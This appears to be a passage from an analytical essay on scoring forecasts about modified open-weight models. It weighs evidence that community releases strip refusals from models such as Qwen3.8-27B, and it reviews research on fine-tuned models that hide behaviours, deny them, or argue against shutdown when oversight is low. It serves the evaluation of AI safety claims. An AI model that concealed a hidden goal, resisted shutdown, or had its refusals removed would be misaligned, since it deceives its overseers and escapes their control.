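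Unpublished failures and combined methods don't affect this verdict, because the forecast needs only one success by any method.

The evidence on ability is weaker. The largest average loss among the four releases that beat Young's best edits was 0.94 points over five benchmarks, so one benchmark could have dropped 4.7 points while the other four stayed the same. Benchmarks can also miss side effects. Fafuła's ablated models became more optimistic about share prices but answered repeated questions as consistently as their originals, so a consistency test wouldn't have revealed the change.

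The forecast is therefore correct as defined. If it had also set a limit of $100, the verdict would depend on whether the maker had documented the cost.

### Whether the newest Qwen resists removal

The forecast "The newest Qwen resists removal" is harder to score because "resists" could mean that nobody can bring the model's refusal rate below 10%, or only that removing its refusals is harder than it was for an earlier Qwen. "The newest Qwen" also needs a name and a date, which here are Qwen3.8-27B and August 2026, when it was released.

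The original refused 89.9% of Young's requests, and Young's four edited versions refused 14.0%, 38.0%, 40.4% and 74.3%. An evaluator could have found further support in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, where the older Qwen3 lost no refusals. Yet one public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of Young's requests (95% interval 0.9% to 2.4%), again with average ability within a point of the original's. The claim is therefore false if "resists" means that nobody can get the refusal rate below 10%.

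Young's edits fell short because of limits on the search, not because better edits were impossible. Each search stopped after 100 trials, and the study capped how much an edit could change the model's first word. For the optimisation-based edit, the best version within the cap gave 63 apparent refusals on the 100 development requests, but the same search also found a version with 21, which Young could have chosen if the cap had been twice as high.

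Luck probably mattered too. A public model that someone else made with the same method and default settings refused 26.4% of the test requests, while Young's refused 40.4%. Young therefore calls the refusal that remained under the study's budget "an upper bound, not a floor".

Whether Qwen3.8-27B is harder to edit than Qwen2.5-32B is a separate question, and it remains unresolved. After Young's optimisation-based edits, the newer model refused 34.4 percentage points more often than the older one. Replacing Young's edit of the newer model with the public model made by the same method shrinks the gap to 20.3 points, and subtracting the 13.1-point difference between the original models leaves about 7. This substitution favours the newer model, because nobody looked for a luckier edit of the older one, but a gap that shrinks so much when one run changes can't support a firm verdict. The direction-based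 edits showed almost no difference after the same adjustment.

Young also turned off Qwen3.8's step-by-step reasoning. Leaving it on might have restored some refusals. Anyone who runs the model can also turn it off, so the 1.4% still counts as a success, but the verdict should mention the setting.

### The eight community releases together

The public versions of Olmo-3.1 and Qwen3.8 are the most striking of the eight Young tested. The table compares each of the eight with the best of Young's four edits of the same original model.

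| Original | Refusals after Young's best edit | Public versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.9% | 2 | Both refused less |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.0% | 2 | One refused less (1.4%), one more (26.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.6% | 1 | No clear difference |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 10.8% | 1 | Refused less (0.7%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0% | 2 | One showed no clear difference, one refused more |

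Four public versions refused less than Young's best edit, two refused more, and two were too close to call. So hobbyists don't always do better than a laboratory, but an evaluator who checks both sources will find a version of each of these five originals that refuses less than 5% of the requests.

The four that refused less had also diverged further from their originals, by 0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best edits of the same models. Their makers may have succeeded partly by accepting larger changes. But a large change isn't enough on its own, since one of Young's edits of Gemma-2-27B had a divergence of 0.161 and still refused 26.6% of the requests.

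Drift could matter to someone who wants to change only a model's refusals. If both forecasts had capped divergence at 0.06, neither of the two successful public versions would have qualified. The Olmo forecast would then be unconfirmed. The tested models also would not refute the claim that nobody can bring Qwen3.8's refusal rate below 10%, because Young's best edit left it at 14.0%.

### A hidden goal pursued across tasks

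Now suppose the forecast is that outsiders could fine-tune a particular open-weight model to pursue a hidden goal across tasks. A usable definition might require the model to favour an outcome its instructions never mention, to do so in at least five unrelated kinds of work, and to deny it when asked. The original model, and a copy given the same amount of harmless training, should do none of this.

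Hobbyists have little reason to make such a model, and any who did might well leave the goal off the model card, where keyword searches would look. Researchers, however, have published models with hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2), each of which showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions and steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached.

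These models confirm a narrower forecast, that outsiders can train an open-weight model to hide a political bias, but not the broader one. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, and others appear only in particular situations. None requires the model to work towards one outcome across several kinds of task. The researchers also told each model in its instructions which fictional assistant it was, though not how that assistant behaved.

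*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave only when their instructions suggest little oversight. One argues against shutting down or replacing AI systems. Community fine-tunes rarely come with a control, but each of these models has one trained on the same requests with good answers, so the difference between a model and its control must come from the bad answers rather than from the training as such.

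*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 more research models. Researchers had trained 20 of them on false facts, six on bad advice, six to keep a word secret, and one to favour cats. None of these descriptions amounts to a goal that the model pursues across tasks.

One model conceals a bias and another misbehaves when oversight is low, but this doesn't prove that a single model can do both through a long series of tasks. The public record therefore doesn't show whether this forecast is right.

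Testing more public models might not settle it either. Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI investigator to identify the hidden behaviours. They told it that each model had one and allowed it ten guesses, but it succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when it could just talk to the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. A survey of models that might or might not have hidden goals would probably miss many of those goals.

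### Whether results on refusal carry over

Outsiders can cheaply train away refusal, which developers worked hard to add. Without direct evidence, a forecaster may be tempted to infer that outsiders might be able to add a hidden goal just as cheaply.

The best support for this comes from the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents describing evaluations in which the fictional assistant had shown the behaviour. The documents contained no example conversations to copy, yet the models could behave as described, which suggests that they already had much of the necessary ability. Pretraining text is full of characters who deceive others, so a model may need only a reason to act like one. The defences that fail to stop fine-tuning from removing refusals are also unlikely to stop it from adding a goal.

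However, removing refusals may be unusually easy, because it returns a model to what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why this happens. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. They then derive how much worse the model fits each earlier dataset after a little further training:

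size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the set of safety examples, further training should damage the model's fit to the safety examples about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The derivation relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as that the datasets have unrelated contents, so the exact ratio isn't reliable.

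The experiments do support the general direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises them as showing that undoing safety training consistently produced lower training error than adding it. Models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster once trained on bad examples.

If the theory is right, adding a goal that is rare in the pretraining text should be harder than removing refusals. A goal added with a small dataset should also be fragile, so the next person to fine-tune the model might erase it by accident.

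A hidden goal must also affect many kinds of work, and narrow training doesn't reliably spread that far. Training on bad examples from one field, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests for this effect on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using more than a million replies. The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent across random seeds in only two of the open models. This is evidence against assuming that a narrow fine-tune will produce a broad goal, but weaker evidence about what someone could achieve by deliberately training on many kinds of task. The largest models were the most susceptible, which suggests that larger models could be easier to change in this way.

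Finally, a model can comply with a harmful request in a single reply, but a hidden goal has to last through a whole task. If a long task involves 50 decisions, and the model has a 98% chance at each one of serving its hidden goal without giving itself away, it will get through all 50 only 36% of the time. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, found that every agent tested tended to stray from its assigned goal in long tasks that required it to adapt, and under pressure to do something else. Those agents date from May 2025 or earlier, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so this objection is probably somewhat weaker now.

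Much of the disagreement is about whether the original model has the necessary abilities, which an evaluator can test without training anything. The evaluator openly tells the original model to pursue a harmless goal, such as promoting a fictional brand of tea, and to conceal that goal throughout the five kinds of work. If the model succeeds, training mainly has to make it do by default what it can already do, and the results on refusal are a reasonable guide. If it tries and fails, outsiders would have to teach it the ability, and the low cost of removing refusals is little evidence of what that would cost. If it refuses to try, the test is inconclusive.

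Results on refusal should therefore make a forecaster more confident that outsiders can bring out behaviours a model already shows when asked. They don't show how much further training it would take to produce a hidden goal. Controlled tampering experiments could provide that estimate, but only if they measured hidden goals.

### A reporting form

A report on a forecast can fit on one page:

- **Claim:** the exact original, the behaviour and its test, the pass mark, the permitted methods, the budget, the deadline and the date when the forecaster fixed them
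- **Models:** where and when the evaluator searched, how many first-hand models turned up and how many the evaluator tested
- **Provenance:** the chain from each tested model back to its original, with the evidence for each link
- **Measurement:** results for the modified model and its original under the same conditions, with the judge, its error rate and the effect on ability
- **Confounds:** any that could reverse this particular verdict
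- **Verdict:** one sentence, no stronger than the evidence allows

The table gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports. M and N are original models, and X is the behaviour.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| A public version of M passes the test and M doesn't | "X is reachable from M by the method used." |
| The same, with a documented cost | "Reaching X from M costs at most this much." |
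| A public version passes after someone claimed that nobody could make one | "The claim that X is out of reach from M is false." |
| Only failed attempts | "These methods did not produce X from M within this budget." |
| The same methods and budget on M and N, with repeated runs | "M resisted these methods more than N did." |
| A thorough, dated search finds no version that passes | "The search found no qualifying version by the deadline." |
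| No models that bear on the claim | "Public models give no verdict on whether X is reachable from M." |

When public models don't settle the question, a forecaster can still give a probability but should label it as a judgement and state its basis. For the hidden goal, the basis might be the result of the tea test and a comparison with the research models that behave most similarly.
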